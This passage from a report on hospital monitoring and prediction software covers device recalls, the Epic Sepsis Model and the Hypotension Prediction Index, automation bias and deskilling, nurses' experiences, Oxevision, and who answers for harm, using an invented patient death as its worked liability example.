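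The part of a device that alerts the user can also fail. Dexcom recalled its G6 glucose monitor in November 2025 because a software problem could close the app unexpectedly, MedTech Dive reports. A sleeping user might not notice that the alarms had stopped. Some of Tandem Diabetes Care's t:slim X2 insulin pumps had a speaker fault. The company planned a software update to detect the failure earlier and add persistent vibration alerts, so that warnings would no longer depend on the speaker alone. Abbott's Lingo glucose app came under a recall in the FDA's most serious class on 2 December 2026 because sensors could lose contact with the app and not reconnect, according to Recall Atlas' *Lingo Biosensor App recall (Abbott Diabetes Care, Dec 2026)* (2026). The recall also covered a security vulnerability.

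Clock errors are less obvious because every reading still looks normal. They show up as impossible sequences, such as a rise in oxygen saturation before the nurse turned up the oxygen. When summer time ends, two sets of readings can be labelled 01:30 on the same night unless the database stores universal time. Software can catch many of these errors by lining up the same heartbeats in two devices' recordings and measuring the offset between their timestamps.

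An outage can affect every patient at once. In May 2024, a ransomware attack forced the US hospital chain Ascension to work without its electronic records for weeks. Alerts calculated from the record stop during such an attack, but a bedside monitor with its own alarm can keep working. An attacker who changed readings instead of blocking them would be harder to detect. In January 2025, US authorities warned that a bedside monitor made by Contec had a backdoor that could let an outsider control the device, although they knew of no injuries. Separating medical devices from the rest of the hospital network limits both risks but makes the data harder to combine.

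### The Epic Sepsis Model

A model can predict poorly even when its data are accurate and timely. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a separate product from the Epic Deterioration Index. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before outside researchers published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that test, which used 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

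Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, caught 843 of those with sepsis and missed 1,709. Its positive predictive value was therefore 12% and its sensitivity 33%. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so most of its correct alerts were for patients doctors were already treating. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

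Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. A better threshold would have changed the number of alerts but not the AUROC. A different definition of sepsis could explain part of the gap, because researchers and hospitals disagree about when sepsis begins.

The model's measured accuracy also depends on when its predictions are made. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model on about 77,000 later stays at the same hospital. Its accuracy was 87% when they counted predictions from the whole stay, but 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for suspected infection, the model did about as well as guessing.

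Much of the model's accuracy apparently came from signs that doctors were already worried. Orders for tests and drugs predict sepsis very well in stored records because doctors place them when they suspect it. When a model relies on these signs, its accuracy climbs sharply just before treatment starts. Developers can catch the problem by testing the model only on data from before the first culture or antibiotic.

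A model can sometimes make good use of clinicians' suspicion. The CONCERN score is designed to detect nurses' worry and can alert a doctor who doesn't yet share it. The sepsis model is less useful if it alerts the doctor who has just ordered the culture and so already suspects an infection.

A weak model can still speed up care in the right setting. In a randomised trial at an Ohio emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent alerts from the Epic model to doctors and pharmacists for half of 598 patients. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with alerts and 3.0 hours without. Emergency patients have only just arrived, so it is more likely that nobody has considered sepsis yet, and pharmacists could act on the alerts as well as doctors.

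In 2022, Epic introduced a second version of the model, changed its inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but the model can just as easily learn local doctors' ordering habits. An AUROC for the new version therefore means little unless it is calculated from predictions made before the first culture.

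### Does the Hypotension Prediction Index add anything?

The Hypotension Prediction Index is a score from 0 to 100 for a patient's risk of low blood pressure during surgery. Hypotension is defined as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Software calculates the index from the arterial pressure waveform and usually alerts the anaesthetist at 85. Hatib, Jian and colleagues (2018), who developed the index with its manufacturer, Edwards Lifesciences, reported an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting hypotension 15 minutes ahead.

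Critics argue that much of this accuracy came from how the developers chose their examples. They took "no hypotension" examples from long periods with a mean pressure above 75, but "hypotension" examples from the minutes before an event, whatever the pressure was. A pressure of 72 could therefore appear only before hypotension. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) pointed out this flaw in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias*. In such data, the rule "pressure is below 75" would never give a false alarm, even though many patients stay at 72 for an hour without getting worse.

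If the critics are right, an ordinary blood pressure alarm with a higher limit should work about as well as the index. Mulder and colleagues (2024) tested this in patients having non-cardiac surgery and found that the index at 85 performed much like an alarm at a mean pressure of 72 or 73. Supporters reply that the monitor also displays measurements that help an anaesthetist decide whether low pressure is caused by too little fluid, a weak heartbeat or relaxed blood vessels. That may be useful, but it is separate from prediction.

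Trials have compared the index with usual care, and their results differ:

- Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues (2020) found a median of 8 minutes of hypotension with the index and 33 minutes without it, in a trial with 60 patients in the analysis.
- Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues (2020) found no difference among 214 patients. Clinicians often gave no treatment after an alert.
- Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues (2025) studied kidney injury in 917 patients having major abdominal surgery in Spain. Moderate or severe injury occurred in 6.1% with the index and 7.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

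None of these trials can show whether the index predicts hypotension better than the current blood pressure does. Anaesthetists in the index groups received earlier alerts and, in some trials, a treatment plan. Either could reduce hypotension even if the index only repeated the current pressure. A fair test would give both groups the same treatment plan and compare the index with a simple blood pressure alarm set at 73 mmHg. Unless such a trial shows an advantage, hospitals have little reason to pay for the index as a predictor.

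### Changes after installation

A model that passes its first tests can become less accurate because patients, treatments or equipment change. Researchers call this dataset shift, and it happened suddenly during the pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. The Epic Sepsis Model's daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020.

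Alerts may have increased because the remaining patients were much sicker and COVID-19 can cause sepsis, rather than because the model had become worse. But staff could manage the alert rate in January and no longer could by April, so the alert threshold no longer suited the ward.

A change in equipment can shift the data even when the patients have not changed. If a hospital buys oximeters that read one point lower, more patients will fall below a 90% limit. If the oximeters average over a longer time, fewer brief drops will register. A laboratory that changes its units or test method can push a normal result into a range that raises the model's estimate of risk. Staff may first notice such changes as an unexplained jump in alerts on one ward. A system that logs device models, software versions and settings can match the jump to the date of the change.

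Successful treatment can also make a system's alerts look less accurate than they were, and the effect grows as staff prevent more events. Suppose a system sends alerts for 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without extra care. Staff respond quickly and prevent half of the 40 events. The hospital's records then show 20 events after 100 alerts, a PPV of 20%, although the alerts correctly identified 40 patients.

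An auditor who trusted the 20% might raise the threshold or turn the system off. Retraining on the new records can do similar damage. The records now contain many patients with fast breathing and falling blood pressure who recovered, so the new model gives that pattern a lower risk. Staff then receive fewer warnings and treat patients later, so more patients deteriorate. In a simulation based on intensive care records, Vaid and colleagues (2023) found that a model predicting the risk of death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one such retraining, with sensitivity held at 90%.

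Recording the treatments that follow each alert helps, but it cannot show what would have happened without them. Withholding alerts for a randomly chosen group, as the trials of ward monitoring did, gives much clearer evidence. That is hard to justify once staff rely on a system, so a hospital should collect this evidence before or while introducing it. Afterwards, the hospital could still randomise alerts near the threshold, where their benefit is most doubtful.

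### Silent trials, monitoring and updates

A silent trial, like the one SickKids ran for its rhythm detector, can reveal late laboratory results, missing inputs and excessive alert rates that did not appear in tests on stored data. It also measures accuracy before alerts can change treatment. It reduces the feedback problem but does not remove it, because clinicians still treat the patients they are worried about. It cannot show how staff will respond to alerts, so a trial with visible alerts should follow before the system is used across the hospital.

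Once a system is in use, the hospital can monitor its inputs, outputs and outcomes. Missing readings or a shift in average saturation may be obvious within a day. A change in the alert rate may take a week to detect, and a change in outcomes takes longest. If a hospital sends ten alerts a day and PPV falls from 17% to 12%, it needs about 400 alerts, or 40 days, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a standard statistical test. Separate figures for different wards and groups of patients take longer still, but without them a hospital could miss a fault that mainly affects patients with dark skin.

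When somebody finds a fault, staff and patients need a fallback. Ward staff can return to scheduled checks and a points score on paper if they still practise both. An insulin pump can return to its preset background rate, but only if the pump itself works. For the t:slim X2 fault, the FDA told users to switch to another method of insulin delivery, so each user needed pens or syringes at home. The fallback must also not depend on the part that failed. If an oximeter is faulty, for example, switching to a second prediction model that uses the same oximeter will not help.

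Updates can introduce new errors while correcting old ones. A cautious hospital runs the new version alongside the old one without using its output in care, examines the patients for whom the outputs differ, then introduces it on one ward with a quick way to revert. This takes weeks, which is reasonable for a small gain in accuracy but too slow for a fault that is already harming patients. In the US, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for specified future changes, so that each one doesn't need a new review. Taylor lists final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

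## How do clinicians behave when they depend on these outputs?

Clinicians who depend on automated outputs sometimes follow wrong outputs and sometimes ignore right ones. Researchers call the first error automation bias. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides it into errors of commission, such as giving a drug because software wrongly recommended it, and errors of omission, such as leaving a patient alone because no alarm sounded. Ignoring right outputs often results from alarm fatigue, but a clinician may also dismiss an alert because the patient looks well.

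The same nurse can make both errors in one shift. In the earlier example of a 25-bed ward, software ran 2,400 tests a day and sent about 25 alerts, of which 0.8 were true. It also missed one deteriorating patient every five days. A nurse who assumes that an alert is false will be right 97% of the time, and one who assumes that a patient without an alert is stable will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But over five days, the first assumption would lead staff to ignore four true alerts, and the second would lead them to overlook one deteriorating patient. Telling staff to trust the software less might correct the second habit, but it would make the first worse.

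Surveys tend to sort clinicians into types. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at one Romanian hospital in early 2025 and classified 27% as over-trusting, 41% as balanced and 32% as resistant. The groups are based on what nurses said they would do rather than what they did, and a nurse who resists alerts may still be reassured when there are none.

### Experiments with wrong advice

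Automatic ECG readings offer the longest record of how doctors use computer interpretations, because ECG machines have printed them beside the trace for decades. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, asked 30 junior doctors to interpret ten ECGs with and without the computer's reading. A correct reading raised the share of findings that doctors got right from 53% to 68%. With a wrong one, the share fell from 57% to 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. But doctors gave the same wrong answer as the computer 68% of the time when they could see its reading, and 35% of the time when they could not.

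Similar errors have affected real patients. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of patients whose ECGs a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Doctors accepted the label in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting.

*The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* found mistakes in the automated readings of 193 of 526 patients (37%, although the paper gives 39%). In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, physicians changed about 30% of 159,630 readings. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 25%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28%. Some of these changes may have been wrong, so the rates don't show which group was most accurate.

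The best-known experiment with AI is Jabbour and colleagues' *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from a standard model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted areas on the chest X-ray.

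| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations should have exposed the biased models because they highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis. Showing them to clinicians recovered 2.3 points of accuracy, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment may overstate how much clinicians would defer to a model on a real ward, where they could also examine the patient.

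Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a newer experiment, closer to ward monitoring, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses watched over patients remotely. Each participant reviewed vital signs and laboratory results for ten cases and rated their concern from 0 to 10. In some cases they also saw an AI's estimate of the risk of an emergency, its notes on relevant data, or both.

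Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When predictions were most wrong, performance fell by over 100%, which presumably means that participants worried more about stable patients than about those heading for an emergency. The notes hardly affected their ratings, even when the data in them contradicted the prediction. Almost all the participants were students, so experienced nurses might have been less swayed by wrong predictions.

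Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. A hospital tool that was wrong that often would probably lose its users' trust within weeks.

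Doctors resisted bad advice much better in a simulated intensive care unit. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), doctors were asked to prescribe fluid and a blood pressure drug for a mannequin with sepsis, before and after an AI recommended doses. They rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones.

They had an advantage over the radiologists because they had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, and because the unsafe advice was fairly easy to recognise. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports a related experiment with six simulated sepsis patients, in which doctors who tested the cases in advance agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. However, the physicians in Festor and colleagues' study looked longer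 at unsafe recommendations but did not go back to the monitor or chart to investigate them. Looking longer at the recommendation alone would probably not be enough to catch a dose that was only slightly wrong.

A tool can be beneficial on balance even if it causes automation bias. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an X-ray experiment, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after wrong feedback. At those rates, the AI would improve average accuracy if it was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who gained 13.0 points with correct feedback and lost 9.6 with wrong feedback, the break-even point is about 42%. Average accuracy is a poor measure of a tool's overall benefit if its rare errors are the dangerous ones, or if they all affect the same group of patients.

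### Do clinicians lose skill?

A clinician may also become worse at a task after handing part of it to a machine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious areas on the live video.

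The centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the doctor had it, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. The comparison included only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

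The association remained after adjustment for several other factors (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The study cannot show that the AI caused the drop, because patients or workload may have changed between the two periods in ways the researchers did not measure. Even if AI did cause it, the doctors may not have lost skill. All 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months seems a short time to lose an ability built up over so many. They may instead have searched less carefully when nothing on the screen directed their attention. If so, the drop should be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill.

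The result applies most directly to people who watch live signals all day, such as technicians who monitor ECGs from a central station. They too search a moving display for rare events, most of which software marks for them. It applies less well to ward nurses, who have never watched continuous vital signs and so have no such habit to lose. They could still fall out of the practice of counting breaths, feeling for cold hands or noticing that a patient has become confused, mainly if the hospital uses continuous monitors to replace bedside checks.

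There is little direct evidence on this risk. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that few of the studies it covers mention loss of skill and none tested it systematically over time. Axios' *Nurse AI adoption lags behind doctors* (2026) reports that a group convened by the American Nurses Association fears that overreliance will erode clinical judgement. This is the opinion of experienced people rather than a measurement. Unaided practice is also an imperfect standard, since nurses in the London sensor study recorded a breathing rate of 18 suspiciously often.

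Some scores would get worse if nurses' habits changed. The CONCERN score, for example, partly reflects how often nurses check a patient. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, one of its developers explains that it would not work without nurses' decisions. If nurses began to wait for the coloured label before making an extra check, the score would lose that signal.

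### What nurses report

According to Limongi's (2026) editorial in *Deciding with the machine*, nurses receive most of the alerts but have the least say in how the systems are designed. Nurses' accounts describe pressures that experiments leave out.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in February 2026, opens with Adam Hart, a Nevada nurse who was helping in his hospital's emergency department. A sepsis alert had flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter under the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys might not clear the fluid and it could collect in her lungs. He warned the charge nurse, who told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise the woman's blood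 pressure instead.

The article does not establish whether the woman had sepsis, so the alert may have been correct. The danger came from a protocol that required an order for fluids after an alert, without a check for kidney failure. The account is Hart's own, and the hospital would not discuss the case, so nobody can say what the fluids would have done.

The article also covers the BioButton, a chest sensor that UC Davis Health in California tried in a bone marrow transplant unit for about a year. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, found its alerts vague, and when she checked on the patients, they were often fine. UC Davis decided against adopting the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. This is the article's most convincing example because Beebe and her employer had little reason to agree.

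Houston Methodist, a hospital system in Texas, uses the same sensor, the BioButton, for all patients outside intensive care and had a different experience. Its officials told Fortune (2024) that the device had improved care and reduced nurses' work, though some nurses feared it could replace them. The setting could explain the difference, because transplant nurses already watch their patients closely, while a patient on an ordinary ward may see nobody for hours. But the officials had chosen the product, and the article doesn't compare these wards with wards that lack it.

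Elven Mitchell, another nurse in Scientific American's article, works on a rapid response team at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California and estimates that half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. That would be far better than most early warning scores achieve. Mitchell mainly complains that hospital policy requires staff to assess every flagged patient, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser's earlier study found fewer deaths with remotely reviewed alerts. The finding and the complaint could both be true if the programme helps patients overall but leaves some with less attention from nurses.

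Wells and Park (2026) take a broader view in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry. They listed the tools that nurses named in focus groups, added others from industry and news sources, and refined the list in a workshop. The report opens with the night shift of Susan, a fictional nurse based on several real nurses' experiences. An unnamed "virtual nurse" interrupts her as she checks on one patient and sends her to another. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

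Wells and Park argue that hospitals often give nurses untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. Their method can reveal problems that accuracy statistics don't measure, such as the time nurses spend correcting software, but it cannot show how common these problems are. Their composite character also experiences in one shift what might happen to several nurses over months. The report is not fully independent evidence, since it cites the Scientific American article and a survey by the union National Nurses United to support this argument.

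Published research on wearable monitors is more favourable. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that continuous monitoring often made nurses more aware of their patients' condition, but also that staff recorded the same measurements in two systems. Nurses in the surgical pilot found most alerts useful. Intensive care nurses in *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called AI potentially useful for alerts, although the study did not establish that AI improved their decisions.

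Both bodies of evidence are selective. Journalists and unions hear most from nurses with complaints, while research teams tend to study wards that agreed to try a device and had extra support. Still, the nurses fairly consistently ask for specific alerts that come at a rate they can handle and that they are allowed to disagree with.

### Oxevision

Oxevision, a camera system for psychiatric wards, shows how staff can ignore alerts and over-rely on a system at the same time. Wells and Park examine it in depth, along with two other tools, and compare the company's claims with conditions at work. An infrared-sensitive camera in the patient's bedroom lets staff view live video and, in some circumstances, measure pulse and breathing rate without touching the patient. Hospitals can set it to alert staff when, for example, a patient enters the bathroom or a blind spot, according to Bindmans, the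 law firm that represents the campaign group Stop Oxevision.

Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* reported in October 2026 that half of England's mental health trusts (the public bodies that run the hospitals) have used the camera system. The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into deaths of mental health patients in Essex, has been examining the system's role. A lawyer for bereaved families said that staff relied heavily on a system sold as an aid, and that they had muted alerts and left one patient alone for nearly 30 minutes before finding her unresponsive.

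At least one trust tried to prevent such reliance. Its procedure, quoted in the Lampard Inquiry's *Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence Paper* (2026), described Oxevision as a "safety net" between required observations, which staff were to carry out as usual. This is hard to follow on a busy night, because a nurse can check a breathing rate from the office in seconds and a visit takes longer. But a visit also shows whether the patient is distressed and wants to talk.

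The company's head of patient safety told the inquiry that the system had helped staff respond to a risk of serious harm in 1,774 incidents. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of these incidents staff would have noticed anyway. The lawyers' cases, in contrast, come from deaths, so they leave out occasions when an alert worked. Edwards reports in *Mental health services in Essex* that two Oxford statisticians reviewed the research for the inquiry and found only "limited and cautious support" for the technology. They found no strong independent evidence that it made patients safer.

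Monitoring can also harm patients directly. The mother of a woman who died in an Essex hospital said the camera had made her daughter more afraid of being spied on. Staff on a psychiatric ward cannot assume, as staff on a surgical ward usually can, that a sensor does not make the illness worse.

In March 2026, England's health ombudsman ordered the Essex trust to compensate a patient for failings in its use of Oxevision. The trust now keeps the system off unless the patient gives informed consent, according to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). In October, families' lawyers urged the Lampard Inquiry to recommend suspending Oxevision across England (EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026)). The inquiry's chair had said she would make interim recommendations if she found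 an urgent risk to patients (Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026)).

### Does a human in the loop make a system safe?

Hospitals and manufacturers often answer worries about AI by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, but the protection this gives varies widely. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Physicians who performed as they did in the intensive care simulation would stop 46 of the 50, while radiologists who performed like the inexperienced group in the mammogram experiment would stop about ten. The physicians would also reject around 275 sound recommendations, which is harmful only if their own plans are worse. A person made the final decision in both studies, but the tasks differed, so the comparison only illustrates the range.

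A person needs at least four things to correct a machine: time, independent information, skill and authority.

Lack of time is often the first obstacle to checking an alert. A nurse needs about five minutes to take a full set of vital signs, so checking all 25 alerts a day in the earlier ward example would take about two hours, almost all of it spent on false alerts. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. However, Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested 120 medical students and found that neither interruptions nor more complex tasks had a clear effect on automation bias. Even in the simplest scenarios, about two thirds of the students followed a false alert.

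A person who sees only the machine's data will tend to share its errors. If an oximeter reads five points too high, a nurse in a remote monitoring centre sees only the falsely healthy number, while a nurse at the bedside might also notice blue lips or fast breathing. Hart could overrule the sepsis protocol because he had seen the catheter. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to software more when its output was harder to check. Remote review therefore gives less protection than it appears to, unless the reviewer can quickly ask someone to look at the patient.

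Junior staff and non-specialists benefit most from a tool's good advice but are also more likely to accept its bad advice, and they cover many wards at night. If a hospital buys a tool to make up for a shortage of specialists, there may be nobody on duty who can tell when the tool is wrong.

In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, 40% of nurses whose workplaces used automated scores to predict outcomes said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024). The union opposes many uses of AI, and its members may not represent all nurses, but the question was factual, so attitudes probably did not distort the answers much. Formal permission to overrule is also of limited use to nurses who expect to be punished for using it, and the Romanian nurses who most intended to override alerts also felt least safe speaking up in their teams.

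When any of these conditions is missing, adding a person may mostly change who gets blamed. An implanted defibrillator relies on testing and good settings instead, because nobody could approve a shock in time. A hospital that cannot give its ward staff time to check alerts should reduce the number of alerts rather than rely on staff to catch errors.

### Designs that might help

Showing clinicians the signal quality is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, so users needed to know when its input was poor. A ward monitor could similarly mark a saturation of 89% as unreliable if the pulse signal is weak. But nurses might then dismiss a real drop in saturation in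 a patient with cold hands, so the screen should prompt them to check both the probe and the patient.

A system can also withhold predictions when it is uncertain. COMPOSER, a sepsis model in San Diego, labels a case as uncertain when the patient is unlike those in its training data. According to Fortune (2024), sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points at two emergency departments after it went live, in a before-and-after study of more than 6,000 admissions. The study tested the whole system, so the benefit may be unrelated to this feature.

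*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested the effect of wrong and withheld predictions on 259 clinicians. Their accuracy was 66% without AI and 56% with wrong predictions, but recovered to 64% when the system withheld those predictions. However, when predictions were withheld, clinicians left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Clinicians with experience of AI did not show this increase, so training might prevent it. Displaying "no prediction, assess the patient" also seems safer than leaving the space blank.

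Some evidence supports asking clinicians to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. The physicians who rejected 92% of unsafe advice had committed to a judgement first, as had the participants in the X-ray experiment, who lost only 4.8 points when the feedback was wrong. Neither experiment compared this order with seeing the AI's judgement first, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. The method suits treatment recommendations better than alarms, because an alarm is often what prompts the nurse to think about the patient. An alert could still show the change in vital signs first and the risk score a moment later.

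Explanations have protected clinicians against wrong advice less well than their advocates hoped, but they may still save time. A nurse knows what to check after reading "breathing rate up from 16 to 26 since midnight", but not after reading "risk 74%". Beebe complained that the BioButton's alerts were vague. The Ohio State results suggest that such details have less influence when a bold risk estimate appears next to them. For some alerts, leaving out the estimate might work better than explaining it.

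Training can include deliberate errors. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people operate a simulated process-control system with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced its failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations for clinicians that include intentionally wrong AI advice. Hospitals could use the same sessions to test the software. The Ohio State researchers argue that evaluators should measure people and software together, with good, mediocre and poor predictions, before a hospital relies on either.

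The obvious way to prevent loss of skill is regular practice without the tool, but no trial described here shows how much practice is enough. On a ward, nurses could keep taking some sets of vital signs by hand. Six sets a day for 25 patients take about 12.5 hours of nursing time. One set a day takes about two hours, keeps nurses in practice and gives them an independent check on the sensors. A hospital can safely drop the other five only if its sensors are accurate enough, and the wearable devices tested so far are not accurate enough for blood pressure.

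## Who answers for harm when a decision rested on automated analysis?

When care goes wrong after an automated analysis, several people and companies may have contributed, and the one who pays is often not the one most at fault. Three things are easy to confuse:

- Explaining a decision means giving an account of what happened and why.
- Being responsible for it means having had a duty to act differently and a fair chance to do so.
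- Paying for the harm means compensating the patient or family. An employer, insurer or manufacturer may have to do this even if it did nothing careless.

Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2022), in *Accountable AI for Healthcare IoT Systems*, define accountability as an obligation to explain and justify conduct. They point out that somebody must also be able to question the explanation and impose consequences, so software that explains its output does not by itself make anyone accountable. This is harder when many people and companies supplied parts of the system, a difficulty they call the problem of many hands.

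### One death and five parties

In this invented case, a patient with dark skin is recovering from bowel surgery on an ordinary ward, wearing a wireless pulse oximeter. Software sends alerts to the nurse's phone, and the bedside unit is silent at night.

- **23:00.** A physician increases the patient's dose of an opioid, a painkiller that can slow breathing.
- **01:10.** The software sends an alert for a saturation of 88%. The nurse finds the probe loose, refits it, sees 93% and silences the alert.
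- **01:50.** A second alert reports 87%. The nurse is helping someone else, assumes that the probe has slipped again and silences the alert from the phone.
- **02:14.** Saturation reaches 82% and the software sends a third alert, but the hospital's wireless network holds it up for 17 minutes.
- **02:34.** The nurse, who received the alert at 02:31, reaches the bed. The patient is not breathing, and resuscitation fails.

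The hospital was running version 4.1 of the software. Version 4.2, which the maker had released three months earlier, sounds a bedside alarm if a phone does not confirm delivery within a minute.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | Records that would show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Two alerts and a loose probe, among 31 alerts that shift, most of which needed no action | Visited at 01:50 or sent a colleague | Alert and phone logs, staff roster |
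| Physician | The new opioid dose, but not the alerts | Ordered closer checks after the increase | Prescription, notes, call log |
| Hospital | Three network failures that month, and an update waiting | Repaired the network, installed version 4.2, kept a bedside alarm | Network log, repair requests, update history |
| Software maker | Another hospital's complaint that alerts could wait unnoticed | Warned every customer directly instead of only in the release notes | Complaint file, risk analysis, release notes |
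| Sensor maker | Tests in which readings on dark skin were two points too high at low saturation | Improved the sensor or put the error in the instructions | Test reports, instructions, raw signal |

A network engineer could explain the 17-minute delay without being responsible for it. The nurse may be partly responsible but would probably not pay, because employers generally have to compensate people their staff harm through negligence at work. The software maker might have to pay under product liability law even if its engineers had been careful.

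### What would the family have to prove?

To win a negligence claim, the family must show that someone owed the patient a duty of care, failed to meet a reasonable standard and so caused the death. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that clinicians in England are not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what they did and that opinion is logical. Many nurses might admit to silencing an alert from a phone, but doing so would be hard to defend for a patient whose opioid dose had just gone up and whose probe the nurse had refitted 40 minutes earlier.

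AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that jurors may blame a radiologist more for disagreeing with AI that turned out to be right, but may be more forgiving if the AI produces false positives or omissions. If the same applies to nurses, a jury that hears only about the two silenced alerts will probably judge the nurse more harshly than one that hears about all 31.

Causation may be the hardest part. Suppose experts estimate that the patient had a 90% chance of survival with treatment just after 01:50, 60% at 02:17 and 5% at 02:34. The nurse took three minutes to arrive, so 02:17 is when treatment would have begun without the network delay. For a patient who died, the chance that earlier treatment would have prevented the death is:

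(chance with earlier treatment − chance with actual treatment) / (1 − chance with actual treatment)

This assumes that anyone who would survive late treatment would also survive early treatment. The result is (0.60 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 58%, for the network delay and 89% for the silenced alert at 01:50. Both exceed 50%, the usual standard of proof, so a court could find that both caused the death. The figures total more than 100% because either a visit at 01:50 or a working network might have prevented the death.

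If the experts estimated the chance at 02:17 to be 45% instead of 60%, the result for the delay would fall to 42%. The family would then normally lose that part of the claim, although some US states award partial compensation for a lost chance of survival.

Clock errors can also shift the blame. If the phone's clock was ten minutes fast, the third alert really arrived at 02:21. In that case, the network caused seven minutes of the delay, and the nurse took 13 minutes to reach the bed instead of three.

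### When is the software a medical device in the US?

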